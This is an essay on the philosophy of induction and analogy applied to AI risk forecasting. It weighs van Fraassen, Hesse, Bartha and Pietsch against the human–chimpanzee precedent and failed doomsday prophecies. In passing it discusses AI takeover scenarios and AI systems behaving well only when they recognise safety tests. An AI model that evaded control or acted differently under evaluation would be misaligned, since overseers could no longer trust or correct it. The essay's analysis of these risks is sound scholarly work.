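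John Norton thinks van Fraassen ended up with skepticism about all induction. In *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), Norton says he cannot understand the two pages in which van Fraassen tried to escape this problem. He also points to van Fraassen's later writings. Van Fraassen called inductive logic "a make-believe theory" in 1985 and denied in 2007 that there is any such thing as induction. Norton concludes that van Fraassen's selective skepticism was based on a general one all along, and that "constructive skepticism" would have been a better name for his position.

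Van Fraassen and his defenders have several replies. One is that taking a small risk doesn't oblige a person to take a larger one. In his words, there is no rule that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb". Claims about observable things go beyond the evidence, but by less than claims about electrons do. In a 2003 reply, he and Bradley Monton explained why he doesn't retreat to what people have already observed. If science aimed only at that, scientists would have no scientific reason to perform experiments that produce something new.

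A third reply, noted by Alspector-Kelly in *Should the Empiricist be a Constructive Empiricist?*, is that van Fraassen claims only that constructive empiricism is a coherent option, not that everyone should adopt it. Van Fraassen holds that any consistent opinions are rational, so he doesn't think people who believe in electrons are irrational. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), defending him in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, add that it is a mistake to read him as doubting one type of inference only when it leads to unobservable things.

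The dispute shows that a clear boundary between two kinds of things is not enough to keep doubt about one from spreading to the other. The reason for the doubt must also apply to only one of them. Everyone can tell Jupiter's moons from electrons, whatever they say about borderline cases, but Rosen showed that "it goes beyond the evidence" applies to claims about both. Similarly, people can usually tell AI from bread, but "it is new" applies to both.

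Van Fraassen's third reply does keep doubt about AI precedents from spreading to all induction. Someone could likewise choose to use precedents for bread and not for AI, and they would be consistent. But they would have given nobody else a reason to do the same, and they couldn't tell a government that it is making a mistake when it relies on the history of electricity as a precedent for AI.

A parity charge can also apply to the view of the person who makes it. Van Fraassen objected that restricting science to what people have observed leaves scientists no motive for new experiments. *Expanding the Empirical Realm* argues that a "strikingly similar" objection applies to his own view. If science only needs theories that fit what people can observe now, it has no reason to extend their powers of observation, which might reveal something the theories get wrong. Van Fraassen has answered that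 science can also have other aims, such as finding theories that cover more.

### Three charges against rejecting precedents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructive empiricists who deny induction should not argue that current theories are probably false because past ones were, since that argument is itself an induction. People who reject AI precedents face a similar charge, that their ground for rejecting them is an induction about when analogies fail. Opponents often conflate this charge with two others, that these people still make predictions about AI and that their ground for rejecting precedents applies to everything. The table shows which of the three charges apply to each of four positions that someone might hold.

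| Position | Still predicts | Ground is an induction | Ground applies to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is new, so no past case counts, and it will ruin us | Hit | Not hit | Hit |
| AI is new, so no past case counts, and I predict nothing about it | Not hit | Not hit | Hit |
| No past case counts, because people misjudged every earlier technology | Not hit | Hit | Not hit |
| No earlier technology surpassed its makers, so none shows whether we can control one that does | Not hit | Not hit | Not hit |

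The charge of still making predictions applies to someone who rejects all precedents about AI but still forecasts what it will do. A person can avoid it by withdrawing the forecast or by admitting that AI resembles something in at least one relevant respect. It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who refuses to compare AI with farming but openly relies on what people have learned about minds, programs and chips.

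Anyone who rejects *every* past case because of a record of failed analogies is open to the charge of using induction, since that record consists of past cases. They can reply that they are only borrowing their opponent's standards, by which we should learn from the record, and the record of analogies is bad. This is a fair way to challenge an opponent, but it gives them no reason of their own to expect the next analogy to fail, so they can't recommend a policy on the grounds that it will. The person in the last row of the table also learned from experience that capability can affect control, but this is consistent with their position because they never rejected experience as a whole.

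Doubt about AI precedents spreads to everyday inductions, such as those about bread, only if the reason for the doubt applies to everything. Newness is such a reason when it is all a person offers, whether or not they make forecasts. So is the bare claim that AI *might* turn out differently, or that nobody can prove it won't.

### "But AI is different"

The essay *But AI is Different* (2026) argues that people who worry about superintelligence reject precedents too easily. It gives three examples. When told that rulers controlled coerced populations for millennia, they answer that those populations had human goals and limited power. When told that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximize anything, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would. When told that chip shortages will slow self-improving AI, they answer that a smarter system would find a way around the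 shortage.

The essay calls the premise behind these answers self-sealing, because no observation could count against it. On this premise, superintelligence lies outside every sample and enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle. The imagined system is also described so vaguely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument requires. According to the essay, this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

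This is a good objection to differences that people invent after hearing the precedent. A critic can answer it by naming the difference beforehand and saying what we should observe if it matters, as some already have. The worry that an AI might behave well only during tests was once hypothetical, but researchers now measure how well models recognize tests. The answer about coerced populations also rests on two specific differences between the cases, whereas the answer about chip shortages, that "a smarter system would find a way", could be used against any obstacle.

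The essay's own case against philosophical arguments is weaker. It says that such arguments have a poor forecasting record, but offers one striking example instead of a count. The factions of the Russian Revolution argued fiercely about the working class and the laws of history, yet none foresaw how much economic development would depend on dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. The essay adds that people still disagree about what ended slavery or how much the internet contributed to GDP. It argues that if they can't explain the past with full archives, they should do even worse at predicting something unprecedented. That doesn't follow in general, because an insurer can predict next year's number of car accidents quite well without being able to determine what caused each of last year's.

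One commenter replied that conceptual analysis is unavoidable for some questions. They trust history as a guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. But they find it dubious to infer that AI won't automate all intellectual work from the fact that electricity and television didn't, since there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. They also see no good alternative to conceptual thinking for judging how likely people are to lose power to AI, though they grant that it can leave people deeply confused.

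This seems right about the first stage of any forecast. Someone has to decide whether television is a relevant comparison before they can learn anything from it, and they can't decide that by counting past technologies. But an analysis of the concept of intelligence, like reasoning from mechanisms, still needs support from experience before anyone can use it to predict what a machine will do.

Another comment, signed by an AI agent called Luci, points out that the essay's objection applies both ways. If it is hard to justify taking AI out of a reference class, it is also hard to justify putting AI into one. The comment concludes that we should be very uncertain and therefore cautious. Uncertainty and caution need separate arguments, as the dispute over agnosticism shows.

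### Predicting nothing about AI

The economist Tyler Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody knew at the start what printing, fossil fuels or fire would bring. He therefore thinks every specific scenario for AI is unlikely, including human extinction. He also suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a new world would work.

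Although Cowen is labeled an agnostic, he expects AI to upset most people's plans and the good to outweigh the bad considerably. He also uses precedents to support going ahead. Printing led to the scientific and industrial revolutions, and although it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, he would choose it again "in a heartbeat". He is therefore open to the charge that he still makes predictions and, if he means that no past case is evidence about AI, to the charge that he still uses induction. He probably means only that the long-term effects of great inventions are unpredictable, which he can consistently learn from history.

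The narrower claim allows many forecasts. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* objects that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can foresee what nuclear power will do to civilization. If an AI disaster would happen soon after someone built a certain kind of system, the failure of 15th-century readers to foresee the wars of religion is little evidence about it.

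Scott Alexander replies to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that comforting. We also couldn't calm ourselves by listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts, and giving each a 1 percent chance. We could make the list longer or shorter at will, and its items needn't be equally likely.

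Ignorance isn't evidence of danger either. A fact is evidence of danger only if we would expect it more in a dangerous world than in a safe one. In symbols, with E for the fact and D for danger,

odds of D after learning E = odds of D before × P(E | D) / P(E | not D).

If forecasters would be equally baffled by AI whether or not it was dangerous, their bafflement isn't evidence either way, and someone who started with a 10 percent estimate that AI is dangerous stays at 10 percent. If bafflement were twice as likely in a world where AI is dangerous, the estimate would rise to about 18 percent. But anyone who claims this must explain why bafflement is more likely in that world, and the explanation would be a piece of knowledge about AI.

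Alexander says that we should give a statement a 50 percent probability if we are totally uncertain about it, and uses the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. Ignorance alone can't justify alarm about AI under this rule. Suppose someone knows nothing about whether AI will destroy humanity, enrich it or make little difference. They can't give each outcome a 50 percent chance, because only one of the three can happen. Alexander doesn't use the rule for his own estimate of a 33 percent risk of extinction, which he says comes from long thought about the question. His starship is frightening partly because we know that whoever built it can cross interstellar space, which we can't do.

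*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would call for urgent precautions. Suppose a precaution costs \$1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of \$1 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is at least 1 percent should buy it, but is no longer a complete agnostic. A complete agnostic, who allows any probability from 0 to 1, can't say whether the chance is above that threshold. If they also treat every opinion as reasonable, however firmly it resists evidence, no test of an AI system will ever help them decide.

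Narayanan and Kapoor are agnostic only about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of this risk lack both a reference class and a theory. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, because a physical relationship connects size and frequency. No similar relationship connects small AI failures to human extinction, so forecasters' estimates vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the quarter of AI experts with the highest estimates put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent or more, over a hundred times the figure given by the quarter of superforecasters with the lowest estimates.

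Track records are little help in judging how well someone forecasts rare catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

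These reasons don't apply to bread, or even to most questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of test scores and economic effects, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that they have published their own scenario of how AI will probably develop. Their position is harder to defend when they add that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They could answer that comparing two policies is easier than measuring a risk, just as we can know that a seat belt makes a journey safer without knowing how dangerous the journey is. But we know this about seat belts from crashes and physics, so they would need comparable evidence about restrictions on AI.

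They also say that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof, because a state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is about when governments may use their power, so someone can accept it and still think extinction quite likely, just as someone can think a defendant is probably guilty and still accept that the court should acquit.

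### If no difference ever counted

A defender of precedents could take the parity argument to its extreme. Whenever a critic names a difference between AI and some past case, the defender could reply that every predicted case differs from every past case in some way, and that the critic still relies on induction in daily life, for example by expecting bread to be nourishing.

If that reply always worked, no difference could defeat an analogy. Thomas Reid's argument that the other planets have inhabitants would survive the objection that Mars has no breathable air. Someone could argue that AI will turn on us because a chimpanzee mauled its keeper, or that it won't because golden retrievers are loyal. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a person could find precedents for any outcome and for its opposite. With no way to dismiss any of them, they would be as unable to predict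 AI as someone who rejects every precedent.

The parity premise therefore holds only if the reason for doubt applies to both cases and no other difference between them matters to the prediction. The defender has to argue for both conditions. Replying "You trust bread" answers a critic who says only that AI is new, but not one who says that no earlier technology could recognize a safety test. Bread can't recognize a test, so the second critic's reason for doubting AI precedents isn't a reason to doubt bread.

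## Tests for rejecting one precedent and keeping another

Anyone who keeps some precedents about AI and rejects others has to show which differences matter. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, which are easiest to judge on real examples. People who fear AI often cite humans' domination of chimpanzees, while people who dismiss that fear often cite the failure of earlier prophecies of a transformed world.

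### From counting similarities to finding causes

Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and their known differences the negative analogy. In the passages Pietsch quotes, Keynes held that an inference is stronger if the shared features are more comprehensive, if the past cases differ more from one another in other ways, and if the conclusion claims less. But he had no way to weigh one feature against another. If two things have the same colour but different sizes, nobody can say whether they are more alike than different.

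A tally can also count a difference against an analogy when the difference supports its conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes make simple life on Mars more plausible. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like those lakes than it is now. But cold makes life harder, so this difference makes life on ancient Mars more likely.

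The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore looked at how the features within each case are connected. She required that the two cases share some observable features, that these features be causally linked in the known case to the feature being inferred, and that the cases have no known essential difference. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid. In Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

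Her causal condition would have excluded a famous successful prediction. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal objects attract laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too, and he asked for an experiment to check. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points.

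Paul Bartha allows other kinds of link, including statistical ones. He requires a prior association, a clearly stated connection in the known case between the shared features and the inferred one. He also requires potential for generalization, meaning some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. Features that the connection depends on are critical, and a known difference in any of them defeats the analogy.

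In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, Easwaran points out that Bartha's test requires only one shared critical feature and no known critical difference. Bartha defends this low standard with the example of a woman choosing a used car. If she is still considering one car, she should also keep considering a second that shares a feature she cares about and has no known relevant difference. Passing the test makes a conclusion worth investigating but gives it little further support. Bartha also leaves part of the evaluation to "good judgment", which Easwaran thinks comes close to giving up on having a model.

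Pietsch's own test is much stricter. He holds that a prediction by analogy succeeds only if all the differences, taken together, have no causal effect on the predicted outcome while the similarities stay fixed. The differences have to be judged together because two of them can cancel out. Whether a difference matters can also depend on the setting. For example, a burning match won't start a fire where there is nothing to burn. When nobody knows whether a difference is relevant, the prediction is only as probable as the claim that the difference is irrelevant.

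In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky trusts a record of past cases when they are as similar to the new case as they are to one another, and when roughly the same forces seem to be at work in all of them. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. One of his examples is an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas on average. A single precedent can't pass Yudkowsky's test, because there is no second past case to compare it with.

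### The same standard for both sides, stated in advance

People can apply any of these tests selectively, so two tests of consistency are also useful.

One test is to apply the same standard to precedents that favour the opposite conclusion. Someone who dismisses the chimpanzee precedent because it is only one case can't then rely on electricity alone to show that AI will change the economy slowly. Someone who says that religious prophecies are too unlike AI to count has to explain why the origin of life is similar enough.

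The other test is whether the standard was stated before anyone knew which precedents would pass. Any two cases differ in many ways, so a person who looks for a relevant difference afterwards will usually find one. If they examine 20 differences, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of looking relevant by accident, the chance that at least one will is about 88 percent.

Requiring people to state relevant differences in advance can't be an absolute rule, because they often discover what matters by studying a precedent. Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants. Long afterward, scientists suggested that life on Earth began in tide pools, and the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides. That would be a good objection to Reid even though nobody stated it in advance. But a person who finds a difference late should test it on cases they have not yet examined.

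### When "this time is different" was right and when it was wrong

In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that a uranium bomb would be unlike any earlier weapon. They calculated that a few kilograms of uranium could explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. They named the source of the energy as the difference. Earlier explosives rearranged atoms, whereas a uranium bomb would split atomic nuclei, which releases millions of times more energy per atom.

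Admiral William Leahy relied on the older precedents. In 1945 he told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert on explosives. A few months later the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

Leahy's precedents fail Hesse's test, because what made earlier explosives work or fail was their chemistry. Frisch and Peierls identified how a uranium bomb would differ from those explosives five years before one was built, and Frisch had already measured the energy released by splitting nuclei in the laboratory. They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need (they thought about a kilogram, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64), but they were right about the difference, and it was decisive.

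During the internet boom of the 1990s, people made a similar claim, that the old rules no longer applied, and it turned out to be wrong. Hanson has used that boom as a warning about claims that AI is an exception. James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued in their 1999 book *Dow 36,000* that the usual limits on share prices were out of date. They said shares had been no riskier than government bonds over long periods, so investors should be willing to pay far more for them. They expected the Dow Jones index of American shares to more than triple, perhaps within three to five years. It fell below 7,300 in 2002 and did not reach 36,000 until 2021.

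Glassman and Hassett also named a cause in advance, so stating a difference early does not guarantee that it matters. Their argument did worse on the test of applying one standard to both sides. They set aside the historical record of share prices but relied on the record of returns from the same years, which investors had earned on shares bought at the lower prices. A share that pays \$4 a year earns its buyer 4 percent at a price of \$100 but only 1 percent at \$400. By Pietsch's test, the record of returns was therefore a poor guide to returns at the prices they recommended.

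Two cases can't show how often these tests give the right answer, especially when we already know how both ended and can easily see which differences mattered. A fairer trial would score many such claims, as Hanson once proposed.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, uses a comparison with chimpanzees to argue that AI could suddenly become much more capable. Human brains are only three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet humans crossed a threshold to general intelligence. The supplement concludes that AIs can probably do the same.

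Others compare humans with chimpanzees to predict who will be in charge. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) observes that chimpanzees are stronger and faster than people, but people dominate through intelligence, learning and coordination. It suggests that if AI surpasses us in all three, we might "become the chimps".

This precedent is weak on Keynes's test because it is a single case and the differences are large. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for further cases and finds no general pattern of smarter animals controlling less smart ones. Leopards kill chimpanzees, for example, even though chimpanzees are smarter. But some of the differences make the worry stronger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, notes in *The Problem* that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains,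 whereas developers can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips.

Hesse's test requires knowing what caused human dominance, and people disagree about this. Commenters on the forum post cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who credits the ability to learn from others and build up knowledge over generations. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory, and some isolated human groups lost the ability to make boats when their numbers fell too low. Another commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* suggests a related cause, the ability to cooperate on tasks such as hunting large game.

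If culture gave humans their power over chimpanzees, a single brilliant AI might be no more powerful than a person raised by chimpanzees, but a million copies that share what they learn could be more powerful. One commenter replies that a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, so AI could only accumulate it faster than we do and can't have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. Others think speed alone might be enough, since someone who was awake only one day a month would soon be unable to follow what everyone else was doing.

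The candidates for a critical difference, in Bartha's sense, concern what people can do with AI that chimpanzees could not do with humans. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that an AI trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and companies, and that people could get help from other AI systems. It also says that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill kept the power. Starting with few resources may not be a critical difference, since early humans also had very little. However, people can train AI systems, switch them off and ask friendly ones for advice, and chimpanzees could do none of this with humans.

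Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that people can use physics and game theory to understand any future intelligence, whereas chimpanzees can barely begin to understand human politics. This understanding may matter less than it seems, because a chess player can understand the rules completely and still lose to a computer.

Pietsch's test requires the differences to be jointly irrelevant, and nobody has shown that they are. The speed of AI and the ease of copying it favour the AI, while people's control over its training and hardware favours people, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. So the precedent can't support a confident prediction. It may still pass Bartha's much easier test, as long as none of the differences is known to be critical.

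The chimpanzee precedent also fails Yudkowsky's own test for using a record. Adding gorillas and lions would not help, because every pair would still record the success of the same species, humans. He could answer that he uses chimpanzees only to illustrate an argument about causes, but then he would have to support that argument without them.

People who cite the chimpanzees must also count cases in which the less capable side stayed in charge, such as the politicians who kept control over the wartime scientists, if they are to apply the same standard to both sides. Stating the standard in advance is even harder. The book's supplement acknowledges that nobody knows where the threshold is, and that crossing it might take a model three or four times larger or a completely new design. As a result, nobody has named a level of AI capability at which continued human control would count against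 the argument.

The remaining evidence indicates that one species can gain control over another's future without being stronger, and without the other being able to prevent it. That is enough to refute the claim that this could never happen, and to justify studying how it might happen with AI. It is far from enough to support the probability of over 90 percent that MIRI's research leaders would give for human extinction if governments do not respond forcefully. They need their separate arguments about how developers train AI and what goals it will acquire to support that estimate.

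### The failed prophecies

Cold Button Issues, in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, describes Ryan Briggs's argument for the opposite conclusion. Briggs argues that many people have predicted the end of the world or its complete upheaval, and as far as we know they have all been wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned that overpopulation would bring disaster. An adapted version, Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* (2023), takes its title from a prediction Ehrlich made more than 50 years ago. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cites Yudkowsky's past claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but observes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

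Keynes would have found this record more impressive than the chimpanzee example because it contains many cases that differ widely in date, subject and the beliefs of the people involved.

Past predictions of disaster failed for reasons that have little in common and don't tell us whether AI is dangerous. Religious prophecies failed because no god arrived. Ehrlich's predictions of famine failed largely because farmers learned to grow much more food. Predicting a disaster prevents it only if the prediction leads people to act. In the late 1990s, people feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Little went wrong, partly because programmers heeded the warning and repaired a great deal of software beforehand.

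The forecasters may have more in common than the events they predicted. Frightening stories attract attention, and people who tell them rarely face consequences for being wrong. The prior association that Bartha asks for would then be between a way of making predictions and the failure of those predictions. That association also applies to a warning about AI that rests on a charismatic person's certainty about a date. Yudkowsky's mistake about 2010 is a good reason to distrust other dates he gives, but it has little bearing on experiments showing that models can recognize safety tests, because other people can repeat those experiments.

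The record of people predicting the arrival of gods clearly fails Pietsch's test when it is used to draw conclusions about AI itself. Companies are building AI, whereas nobody had built or examined any of the predicted gods, and this difference could affect whether the predicted event happens.

The prophecies in the Book of Daniel are so unlike Ehrlich's that a warning about AI is probably at least as similar to each as they are to each other. A class can therefore pass Yudkowsky's comparison of similarities simply by being very mixed. This class fails his other condition, that roughly the same forces are at work in each case, so rejecting it depends mostly on that condition.

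Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who checks will find that every past prediction of it failed, however good the forecasters were. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from past failures. The problem doesn't affect predictions of famine or revolution, because people survive those events and can check the predictions.

Applying the same standard to both sides would surprise some people who use this precedent. The LessWrong contributor's class of failed beliefs included beliefs in good new worlds as well as evil ones, so it covers promises that AI will end disease and poverty as much as it covers warnings. Confident predictions that nothing much will change, such as Leahy's, have a record of failures too.

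The class also has to be fixed in advance. People tend to call failed predictions prophecies and successful ones forecasts, which guarantees that prophecies have a success rate near zero. If the class includes every prediction that seemed to announce a new world when it was made, it includes Frisch and Peierls's, and the rate is above zero. But Pessimists Archive fairly challenges the other side by quoting Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asks how many years the world has to go on before people admit that their reason for expecting its end was wrong. Anyone who warns about AI should be able to say what would change their mind, even if they can't give a date.

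This record of failed prophecies is therefore most useful as a starting point. Suppose one in a hundred such warnings comes true, and someone then finds evidence about AI that is 20 times more likely if the warning is correct than if it is not. The probability that the warning is correct rises from 1 percent to about 17 percent. The failed prophecies keep that probability well below what the new evidence might otherwise suggest, but they are no reason to ignore the evidence.

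### Where judgment comes in

The tests can give different results even when people agree on the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets suggestive because its conclusion was modest, while Mill appears to have rejected it because we knew so little about what might be relevant. "AI might escape human control" is a similarly modest conclusion about a poorly understood subject. The chimpanzee precedent could support it under Stebbing's standard, but probably not under Mill's.

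The right test depends partly on how the precedent will be used. Bartha's test is enough for deciding which dangers to study, but estimating the probability of losing control of AI requires something closer to Pietsch's stricter test. People make a mistake when they treat a precedent that has passed only Bartha's test as if it had passed the stricter one.

No test settles how similar a past case must be to AI to count as a precedent. Even the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, as Hanson says in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Careful people could still disagree about whether an AI that writes its own training data is a new kind of system or a modest extension of present ones.

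A person could use these tests to reject every historical precedent for a question about AI without becoming an inductive skeptic, because judging that a difference matters requires knowing something about its effects. For example, someone who rejects the chimpanzee precedent because people can switch off a computer is relying on long experience of what happens to programs when the power goes off. MIRI calls the catastrophe it expects "unprecedented" but still draws on precedents for parts of its argument. One is Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best.

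A standard for accepting precedents can be so strict that no precedent could meet it. Someone who demands proof that no difference between past and future cases matters must also reject the inference that tomorrow's bread will be safe to eat, because the flour might be contaminated. They can check for this problem by applying their standard to bread before they apply it to AI. If the standard rules out the inference about bread, it is too strict to use on anything.
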